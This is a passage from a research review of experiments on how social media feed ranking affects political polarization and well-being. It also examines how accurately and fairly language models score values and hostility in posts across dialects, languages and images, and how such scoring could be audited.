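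Engagement ranking may add too little hostility to change how readers feel about the other party. In a feed of 100 posts, half of them political, the percentages from Milli's audit imply about 19 hostile posts in chronological order and 23 in Twitter's order. Four more hostile posts may annoy a reader without changing an opinion that took decades to form. Gauthier's experiment could also easily have missed a small effect, such as the reduction in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations that the alternative feeds produced in Stray's six-month trial.

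Ranking may also affect what people read more than what they think of it. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people choosing to read it by about 40%, though they rarely gave position as a reason. The move made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

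The ranking's effects may also persist after it is switched off, as the accounts people followed on X suggest. If so, an experiment that switches the ranking off after years of use would show no change, because much of the effect has already occurred and remains. This would apply to the 2020 Meta studies too. Gauthier and colleagues point out that in a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook altogether did become less polarized. Leaving removes the followed accounts and the ranking, but also everything else on Facebook, so the result can't show which part mattered.

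Experiments on scattered individuals cannot detect effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Suppose a party's press officer has learned that attacks reach more people than policy announcements. Researchers give a few thousand voters a chronological feed. The press officer has no reason to notice and keeps writing attacks, which those voters now see in chronological order. If the platform changed every feed, attacks might no longer reach more people, and the press officer might write something else. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting their feeds would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because creators would respond.

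The remaining possibility is that ranking has little effect on how much people dislike their political opponents, and that families, parties and television matter far more. The experiments fit this explanation as well as any other. They don't show that feeds have no effect, since experiments that re-ranked posts by their content have changed affective polarization slightly. But a critic who attributes every null result to hidden effects should be able to say what evidence would count against the theory that ranking increases polarization.

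### What happened when Facebook changed everyone's feed

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between people. Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve users' wellbeing. But documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that company researchers soon concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because those posts now did better.

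Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an internal Facebook report from April 2019 on a research trip to the European Union. Politicians there told the team that the change had altered politics "for the worse". In Poland, parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

This is evidence of the kind of effect that experiments on individuals miss. The people who write political posts said they had changed what they wrote because of the ranking. Their account carries some weight because they were admitting to their own behavior, though a politician who has turned nasty has an obvious motive to blame the algorithm. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's history as an example of how little control engineers have over the outcome once people adapt to a ranking.

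The documents don't include a comparison with a Facebook that kept the old formula in 2018, because none exists. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, but added that such content might have risen anyway. Researchers who studied local party pages found that Republican groups had gained starting in late 2018, even though Democratic ones posted more. They couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Facebook defended the change and said partisan divisions had a longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

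Comparing different kinds of page can help a little to separate the effects of ranking from other causes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares more than five million posts from 40 news organisations with pages unrelated to news. If only the news pages lose their audience, a general decline in Facebook use can't be the reason. This method is harder to apply to 2018, because the new ranking weights affected every page and the question is how the people writing posts responded.

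The 2018 evidence makes it likely that Facebook's ranking changed what some parties and publishers wrote, but it doesn't show how much more hostile the public became as a result.

### The people who see the most

The experiments mostly report averages, which can hide larger effects on some users. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on false and inflammatory content and argued that public debate overstates how much of it the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible for that exposure, and how far social media causes wider problems such as polarization. Scientific American quotes their finding that exposure is "concentrated among a narrow fringe" of users. It also notes that a commentary in the same issue of *Nature* called misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

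Ranking could seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is too small to detect. Suppose a ranking pushes one user in a hundred half a standard deviation further towards hating the other party and doesn't affect the rest. The average moves by 0.005 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could detect. If the one in a hundred includes people inclined to violence, the average is the wrong thing to measure. Budak's team seem to agree, since they recommend measuring exposure and mobilisation among extremist fringes, according to Reissman in *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*.

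But concentration also weakens the case against ranking, because people on the fringe often seek out the content they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube in which users reached extreme channels largely through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, rather than through recommendations. A chronological feed would do little for users who have already subscribed to such channels.

Bagchi and colleagues count Budak's review among the work that used the 2020 experiment to conclude that algorithms have little effect on exposure to bad content, so doubts about that experiment also apply to the review. Findings about conspiracy theories and fabricated news also don't show that ordinary hostility, such as insults, is rare. In Milli's audit, participants saw hostility in more than a third of political tweets even in chronological order.

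### Well-being and young users

The experiments that changed how feeds rank posts have found little effect on well-being. Gauthier's participants were no more or less satisfied with life after seven weeks, whichever way they had switched feeds. In Stray's trial, 9,386 adults used either altered feeds or the platforms' own for up to six months. The altered feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, though their users reported slightly more bad experiences on the platforms. In the experiment with the clearest effect on mental health, hiding toxic posts made it worse.

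These studies don't show that social media is harmless, because participants kept using the same apps, with the same friends, notifications and endless scrolling. Only the posts or their order changed. Stray's extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also scrolled on a phone saw the platform's usual feed there, which would dilute any effect, good or bad.

General well-being may also be too blunt a measure. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations fitted to what people actually wanted with ones fitted to what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. But afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The experiment supports the worry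 that people's behaviour is a poor guide to what benefits them. The last finding should also interest platforms, because it suggests that catering to actual wants could eventually reduce retention.

The experiments by Gauthier and Stray studied adults, so they can't settle what ranking does to children. The juries that found platforms had harmed young users were judging products and company conduct as a whole, so their verdicts don't show how much of the harm came from the order of posts.

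Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, showed a mock feed to American social media users aged 18 to 24. They used ratings of source reliability to compare the news participants engaged with to the news they said they wanted. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with lower-quality news. Many blamed feed ranking for putting engagement ahead of quality.

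The final sample was 20 people, and the researchers excluded anyone whose choices matched their stated wishes, because they wanted to interview people about the gap. This ruled out only four of the 38 people who got that far, but 38 paid volunteers can't show how common the gap is among young adults.

Kim and colleagues then asked each participant to build a news feed for an invented person. These feeds were higher in quality, and more satisfying to the participants, than a feed built to maximise engagement. Participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity but kept some entertaining posts because they thought nobody would read a feed without them. Choosing for someone else made participants less likely to show off to the interviewer, but it also meant they never had to read the feed themselves every day with something more tempting easily available.

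## Whether models read values in posts accurately and fairly

Value ranking can work only if the model's scores match what people see in the posts, and it is unfair if the model misreads some people's posts more than others'. Both are hard to check because people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

### Grading a model without an answer key

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who built the system of 19 sliders, compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts from X (their appendix says 4,503). At least four people rated each post on the same scale from 0 to 6. The researchers treated the average rating as the right answer and measured how far GPT-4o's score was from it. For comparison, they measured how far each person's rating was from the average of the post's other raters. Both figures are mean absolute errors, which average the size of the differences regardless of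 direction.

Suppose five people rate how strongly a post expresses caring. In the post, a footballer thanks a former teacher. Four of the raters see a story about success and give it a 1. The fifth sees gratitude and gives it a 6, so the average is 2.

- A model that gives the post a 2 has an error of 0.
- Each of the four who gave a 1 is 1.25 points from the average of the other raters, which is 2.25.
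- The fifth person is 5 points from the others' average of 1.
- The average human error is therefore (4 × 1.25 + 5) / 5 = 2.

The model's score counts as perfectly accurate because it matches the average, even though no rater gave that score and the fifth rater's was four points higher. If raters like the fifth were outnumbered on every post, a model could match the average on thousands of posts and still misread every one by their standards.

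Across all 19 values, GPT-4o's error was 0.95, compared with 1.07 for an individual person. The paper lists novelty, pleasure and achievement as the three values on which the model did worse than people, but its table shows that the model did better on pleasure (1.02 against 1.23). The table also shows that the model did worse on personal security (0.63 against 0.46), which is not on the paper's list.

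A model can easily beat an individual at predicting people's average rating of a post. Most of the ratings in *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) are low, because most posts don't express most values. A program that gave every post a 0 on every value would have an error equal to the overall average rating. Judging by the averages in the paper, that error would be about 0.8, which is lower than GPT-4o's, but the program couldn't rank anything.

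For ranking, it matters more whether people also rate highly the posts that the model scores highly. Epstein and colleagues had used GPT-4o with a similar prompt to pick posts for their study, so they could compare how people rated the posts it had scored 4 or more with how people rated the rest.

| Value | People's average rating, posts GPT-4o scored 4 or more | People's average rating, other posts |
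|---|---|---|
| Connection to nature | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Tolerance | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Achievement | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| Power | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 |

The difference was statistically significant for every value except humility. A slider for nature would clearly bring up posts about nature, while one for humility might have almost no effect. The prompt used for the sliders also includes two worked examples and any pictures in the post, so it may be somewhat more accurate.

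### Readers who see different values

The 1,079 Americans who rated posts for Epstein and colleagues disagreed a lot, even though they had to complete a short training and pass a test first. Everyone who rated a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed equality, but only some also saw a strong reminder to be humble about what one can know of other people. Others saw little humility in it. One rater read a post about a coming solar storm as a considerate warning, and another read it as a reminder of the beauty of the earth.

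The raters' own values and politics explain some of this disagreement. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see some values, including humility, pleasure and connection to nature.

The team measured agreement as the rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the 19 values for the same post.

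| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 0.294 |
| A model fitted to that person | 0.334 |

These correlations understate how much people agree. If two people each see only one value in a post, and not the same one, they agree about the other 17, but their correlation is slightly below zero. The order of the rows is more informative. Without extra training, GPT-4o agreed with a reader less than a random stranger did. After training on the 600 posts that raters agreed about most, it agreed with the reader more than the stranger did.

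The fitted model is a small statistical model that adjusts the shared scores for each reader, using their answers to 25 questions about posts that had divided people in a pilot study. This would be practical for a platform because the language model would still need to read each post only once. But the researchers tested it on new posts, not on new readers. The training data included some of each reader's other ratings, so a new reader who had answered only the 25 questions might benefit less.

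Fitting helped men and Republicans more than others, which hints that the shared scores had suited women and Democrats slightly better.

Whether a platform should fit a model's scores to each reader's judgment depends on what the scores are for. If a reader asks for more caring posts, the scores should follow her own idea of caring. But if the platform demotes hostile posts to protect other people, her view of what counts as hostile shouldn't set the scores. Otherwise, if she saw nothing wrong with a slur, the model would overlook it too, and the person it insults would lose the protection.

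### Random and systematic error

How much a model's errors matter depends on whether they affect all authors equally. A platform might subtract 0.01 from a post's ranking score for each point of hostility that a model finds. If the model's ratings are sometimes two points too high and sometimes two too low, at random, readers see posts slightly out of order, but each author's gains and losses roughly cancel out over a few hundred posts.

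If the model instead adds two points whenever a post is written in a certain dialect, every such post loses 0.02. The calm post about a garden, which scored 0.075 under X's August weights, would lose more than a quarter of its score. These errors don't cancel out, and people who write in that dialect lose part of their audience without knowing why.

Ranking magnifies this kind of bias because users see only the top of the list. Suppose two groups write equally good posts, scores follow a bell curve, and a post must beat 90% of the larger group's posts to appear. If the model scores the smaller group's posts half a standard deviation too low, the share of them that appear falls from 10% to under 4%.

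Mean absolute error ignores the direction of errors, so it can't separate the two kinds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues broke their results down by value but not by who wrote the post. Epstein and colleagues had also cut the dataset from 142,652 posts to 89,383 by using GPT-4o to remove posts it judged hard to understand without context. In a test, its decisions matched the majority view of three researchers only 70% of the time. In-jokes, irony and unfamiliar dialects were probably more common among the removed posts, so GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary feeds may be lower than the published figures.

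### Dialect, reclaimed words and reports of abuse

The best-known systematic error concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies of it from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. They had learned this partly from the people who labelled the data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. Davidson and colleagues found a racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

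Newer tests suggest the problem persists, though they are less conclusive. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through toxic-bert, an openly available classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English texts and 0.148 for the standard American English texts. The two collections weren't matched for content, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the gap. Language models have a related problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* whose title says AI makes "covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect".

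Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride, are a harder test because the same word can also be an attack. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave four general language models and four systems built for moderation 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, the best result was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative.

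Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt made some models agree more with the community's labels and others less. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, but mainly because it became more lenient about everything, including real attacks. The models' explanations started to repeat the wording of the definitions regardless of what they decided, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model has understood a post. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

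The models' low agreement with the labels is partly due to disagreement among the labellers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the labels, found that members of the same community hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only 21 people did the labelling, but the result suggests that the majority view of a few hired members of a group may not represent the group's view.

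The annotators' answers also depended on who they thought had written the post. The value classifier behind the sliders doesn't receive the author's account, so it can only infer who wrote the post. Giving it the account might help it interpret slurs, but would also let it judge people by who they are.

Irony causes similar trouble. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it treated the drag queens' mock insults as real ones. Value scores can also be too favorable. GPT-4o gave 2 points for respect to a post that accused a famous swimmer, perhaps sarcastically, of doping.

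People who report abuse often have to repeat or describe it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black". They wrongly flagged posts that answered hate speech, and missed hate speech that didn't use the usual words. On a neighbourhood social network, both moderation algorithms and human users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism.

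A measure of hostility is probably more prone to this mistake than a measure of caring. Under Jia and colleagues' prompt for detecting support for partisan violence, emotional language alone is enough for a score of 2 out of 3. A model could therefore rate an election official's angry post about a death threat as mildly supporting violence.

### Other languages

A company that ranked posts worldwide by the values they express would need a model that works in dozens of languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults and on harmless posts that resemble hate speech. The table shows how well three of the systems told the hateful statements from the harmless posts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well individual native speakers did.

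| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen model was much better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi, so the gap between languages grew. The larger model missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi.

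It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language. It was failing to protect Hindi speakers, but an audit that counted only false alarms would have concluded that it treated them best.

These three systems are built to check requests to chatbots, so detecting hate speech is outside their intended use, and two of the paper's three authors work for a company that makes safety software. Neither fact explains why the same model does much worse in some languages than in others.

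### Pictures and video

Much of what people see in feeds is images and video. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that process both text and images detect hateful memes made in six languages. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed unevenly across languages, and the models' judgements leaned towards Western norms. Machine-translating the captions first, a common shortcut, made detection worse. Showing a model one local example of each category helped.

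Instructions in the local language also helped some models but made GPT-4o mini less accurate on average. It tended to react to rude words in that language even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic.

A picture's background can also affect which values a model attributes to the person in it. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to describe the values of the same person pictured in different religious, national and economic settings. The models' use of religious and economic cues depended strongly on the picture, while their use of nationality came mostly from the text. So a selfie's value score might depend partly on whether the person is standing outside a mosque or a bank.

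Video is a bigger gap in the evidence. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) mentions 2025 research on values in influencers' multimedia posts, so work on this has started. But every post in the dataset that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used contained English text, so a model's accuracy on those posts is weak evidence of how well it would score a wordless TikTok dance or a sarcastic voice-over.

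### Political leanings

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research finding that language models tend to favour Western values and left-leaning beliefs. Such leanings are hard to measure, because a model's answers to political questions can change when the questions are reworded slightly. They matter for ranking if they affect how the model scores posts.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, show that taking on a character's political views can affect how a model judges content. They had six models take a political test in character as each of 200,000 invented people, picked the most extreme characters, and had the models judge whether content was harmful while playing them. Overall accuracy barely changed, but how readily the models called content harmful varied with the character's politics. On political material, the models tended to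 defend their character's side and play down the harm in attacks on the other side.

The researchers assigned these views, so the experiment doesn't show how biased a model is by default. But it shows why a single accuracy figure can't rule out bias. Two models would both be 90% accurate on 100 posts if one missed ten threats against Republicans and the other missed ten against Democrats.

### An audit that could find bias

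An audit for systematic error should record whether the model scored each post above or below the human rating. For each group of authors, auditors would subtract the human rating from the model's score and average the differences. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a consistent penalty would remain. Auditors would need separate ratings from group members and outsiders, and should publish how much the raters in each set disagree. If the model's scores match the outsiders' ratings but not the members', it has probably learned to read the group's posts as outsiders do.

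Matched posts make the result easier to interpret. Auditors could write the same message in two dialects, or change only the party in a threat, and see whether the score differs. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers to write or check these test posts in each language, because translations don't reflect how people write. They also recommend reporting false alarms and misses together, which would expose the problem in Hindi.

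Small samples can make a fair system look biased. If a system has a 10% error rate in each of ten languages and auditors test 100 posts per language, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average, just by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting a language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others' takes about 200 posts per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. At 200 posts per value, auditors would need about 3,800 posts to check all 19 Schwartz values, for each language or dialect and each kind of error.

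Auditors should also look at the feed itself, since a small bias in scores can have a large effect on whose posts get seen. They could rank the same posts once by the model's scores and once by human ratings, and compare how often each group's posts reach the top.

A platform would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed models. Chance and Chang found that the eight systems differed widely in how they treated reclaimed slurs, and that whether a system was a general model or built for moderation did little to predict its performance. One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use in the test as harmful.

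## What happened when feeds were re-ranked for values

Even if a language model scored every post correctly, the resulting feed might not change its readers. Researchers have tested how such feeds affect people on a mock website, in people's own X feeds, and on three platforms at once. They mostly ranked posts to reduce political hostility or to favor constructive posts. None of the experiments used the 19 Schwartz values, so they can't show whether a feed ranked for caring or humility would change anyone.

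### Sixty posts on a mock website

Jia and colleagues, who turned a scale of anti-democratic attitudes into ratings of posts, built a website, PolitiFeed, with real political posts from Facebook. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed. They asked everyone with a feed to read 60 posts, which took about seven minutes on average. All participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer.

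One feed imitated engagement ranking by putting the posts with the most reactions first. The table compares the other groups with the people who read that feed. The effect size is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Group | Dislike of the other party, in degrees | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 | 0.40 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 | 0.25 |
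| Chronological feed | −4.8 | 0.23 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 | 0.20 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 | 0.18 |
| Equal mix of left and right | −1.0 | 0.06 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. An effect size of 0.25 is modest. If we randomly picked one reader from each group, the one with the downranked feed would dislike the other party less about 57% of the time.

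People who read no posts were the least hostile. The most likely explanation is that seven minutes of reading popular political posts made people more hostile, and the downranked feed did so to a lesser degree. The downranked feed probably didn't make anyone friendlier than they were before reading it.

The chronological feed did as well as the downranked one without anybody rating a post. This suggests a platform could get the whole benefit just by not putting the most popular political posts first. But chronological feeds haven't reduced affective polarization in field experiments, so the result may depend on the feed containing only political posts. The engagement feed was also cruder than a real one, since it showed everybody the same popular posts.

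Seven groups allow 21 comparisons. The results for the downranked and replaced posts would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many, so the replication is important. In June 2023 Jia and colleagues recruited 558 new people and ordered one feed by GPT-4's ratings instead of their own ratings. Readers of that feed disliked the other party 5.5 degrees less than readers of the engagement feed, again an effect size of 0.25. The effect size for the hand-rated feed was 0.27, so GPT-4's ratings worked about as well as the researchers' for this purpose.

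Participants felt that the feed with warnings threatened free speech far more than any other feed did. They had no such complaint about the feeds that moved or replaced the same posts. The lack of complaints is poor evidence that people accept downranking, because they can see a warning but can't see that a post is missing from the top of their feed.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked people's real feeds using the same eight attitudes and published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The detailed figures below come from a 2024 draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

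In July and August 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feeds. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of the eight attitudes each one expressed. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About 11% of the posts that participants saw before the intervention qualified.

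After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. The team ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it increased exposure to hostile posts by 23% by adding posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds.

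At the end of the week, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People shown more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans. Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Still, chance is unlikely to explain both results, because the two experiments were separate and each shifted ratings in the predicted direction.

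It is a little odd that the two effects were similar in size, because the changes in exposure were far from equal. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which perhaps 17 were hostile. Removing roughly 15 hostile posts a day warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees, while adding roughly four cooled them by 2.5. Perhaps a few extra attacks from one's own side affect feelings more than the usual number does. With intervals this wide, the similarity may also be a coincidence.

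Short surveys inside the feed asked people to rate their current emotions from 0 to 100. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by 5.1 and 4.4 when they saw more. Calm and excitement didn't change. When the researchers asked afterwards how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media that week, the groups no longer differed. The feed seems to have changed people's moods only while they were reading it.

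Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts. Anyone who scrolled far enough would still reach them, but a rule that stops people from seeing nine in ten of the posts it targets is close to removal for most readers.

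The draft reported no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. In the published study, however, participants with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. They may have given fewer likes partly because they spent less time on the site.

### Five feeds on three platforms

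The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the most realistic test so far. Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative feeds, chose three entries, added two feeds of their own, and ran all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension changed the first few dozen posts each time a page loaded. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own ranking, with the same short loading delay so that participants couldn't tell from the speed which group they were in.

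- *Uprank Bridging* (1,312 people) reordered posts and comments by their Perspective API scores for bridging qualities, such as respect and personal stories. The team dropped one quality, nuance, because its classifier had mostly learned to detect long comments.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (1,400 people) also subtracted points for negative qualities, such as threats and fearmongering.
- *Diverse Approval* (1,433 people) replaced political posts with others that GPT-4o mini expected to appeal to both parties. The team did not systematically check those predictions.
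- *Challenging Stereotypes* (1,391 people) replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Add News* (1,444 people) inserted stories from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings and a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user already saw. These made up at most 15% of the posts.

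The two feeds that use Perspective began on September 6 and the others in October, with Facebook last, two weeks before the election. By the final survey in January, people had used an altered feed for roughly three to four months.

The table shows the results relative to the control group. The polarization measure combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

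| Feed | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
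| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

On average, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the altered feeds narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees. This result is less certain than the one for the overall index because it is significant only at the 10% level. Trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

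The feeds had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. They also did not improve knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

All five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, which the researchers take as a sign that many designs might work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every feed was compared with the same control group. If those 2,729 people happened to become slightly more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five feeds would appear to reduce polarization. The pooled result is better evidence, because the team committed to that test in advance and the effect is in the same direction as in the earlier experiments.

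*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* were the two feeds with significant results of their own, but the trial can't statistically separate them from the other three, so it doesn't establish that they are the designs to adopt. The best two results out of five are usually partly due to luck, and a repeat would probably find smaller effects for both. *Add News* is also not value ranking in the usual sense. It relies on other organisations' ratings of news outlets and matches stories to users by topic, without a model judging what any post expresses. Of the two, only *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* therefore supports the idea of having models score posts for their qualities.

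*Diverse Approval*, the feed closest to the theory of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, though this may be due more to the unchecked model than to the theory.

The reported rise of 19 seconds a day on X seems to describe only the two Perspective feeds, rather than all five. Together, those two feeds changed daily use on the three platforms by −0.37, +0.32 and −0.20 minutes, the same figures the paper gives for all five. A simple average of the five feeds would be about −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12. The figures probably match because the statistical model compares people who are equally far into the trial on the same date, and the control group's time in the trial is counted from the start of the Perspective feeds, a month before the others began. Across all three platforms, the paper's pooled estimate is a decrease of 11 seconds a day, a small loss if it holds for a company's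 whole audience.

Nobody knows why people used X more and Facebook less, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its own account of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

### Feeds that people rate lower

The altered feeds made people's experience slightly worse. This was measured with an index based on survey questions about whether, in the past two weeks, a person had felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline.

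Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and that strangers' posts pushed out posts that users had valued. The last explanation doesn't fit very well, because *Add News* deleted nothing and *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with strangers' posts without a significant drop in ratings.

A lower rating doesn't prove that a feed is worse for the person reading it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* ("SoMe" is short for social media) describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues compared how several ranking algorithms affected people's beliefs. Personalized engagement ranking left participants with the least accurate and most polarized beliefs, but they rated the engagement-ranked feeds as more "insightful".

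A platform that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks could still favour the wrong feed. Value ranking has the same problem, because users who set their own values will judge the result mainly by how it feels to read.

People with *Add News* liked their experience less and were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, so low ratings don't necessarily mean that a feed is good for its readers.

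### How much 0.027 standard deviations is

The pooled effect on polarization is very small by any ordinary standard. If polarization follows a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random person from the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if altering the feed had no effect.

Researchers often make such effects sound larger by converting them to years. The gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of rising polarization. Piccardi and colleagues describe their effect as about three years' worth. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes nearly any intervention look large. Stray and colleagues cite a review of treatments meant to reduce polarization, mostly one-off, that reduced it by 5.4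 degrees on average. By the same conversion, one treatment would undo nine years of rising polarization, which it plainly doesn't, because the effect fades.

The team answers that a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely, whereas people watch a video once. This is the best reason to care about a small effect. A lasting change of 1.5 degrees in tens of millions of people, with no effort on their part, might matter more than a larger one that wears off. The trial gives some support for this, since people still had their altered feeds when they answered the surveys months later. But its main analysis averages the pre-election and January surveys together, so it can't show whether the effect was growing or fading, and the team's suggestion that effects might compound remains a hope.

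The three sets of experiments also measured slightly different things. Jia's and Piccardi's figures cover only feelings about the other party. Stray's 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, and about half of it seems to come from people feeling less warmly about their own. On the other teams' measure, the change would be perhaps 0.7 degrees.

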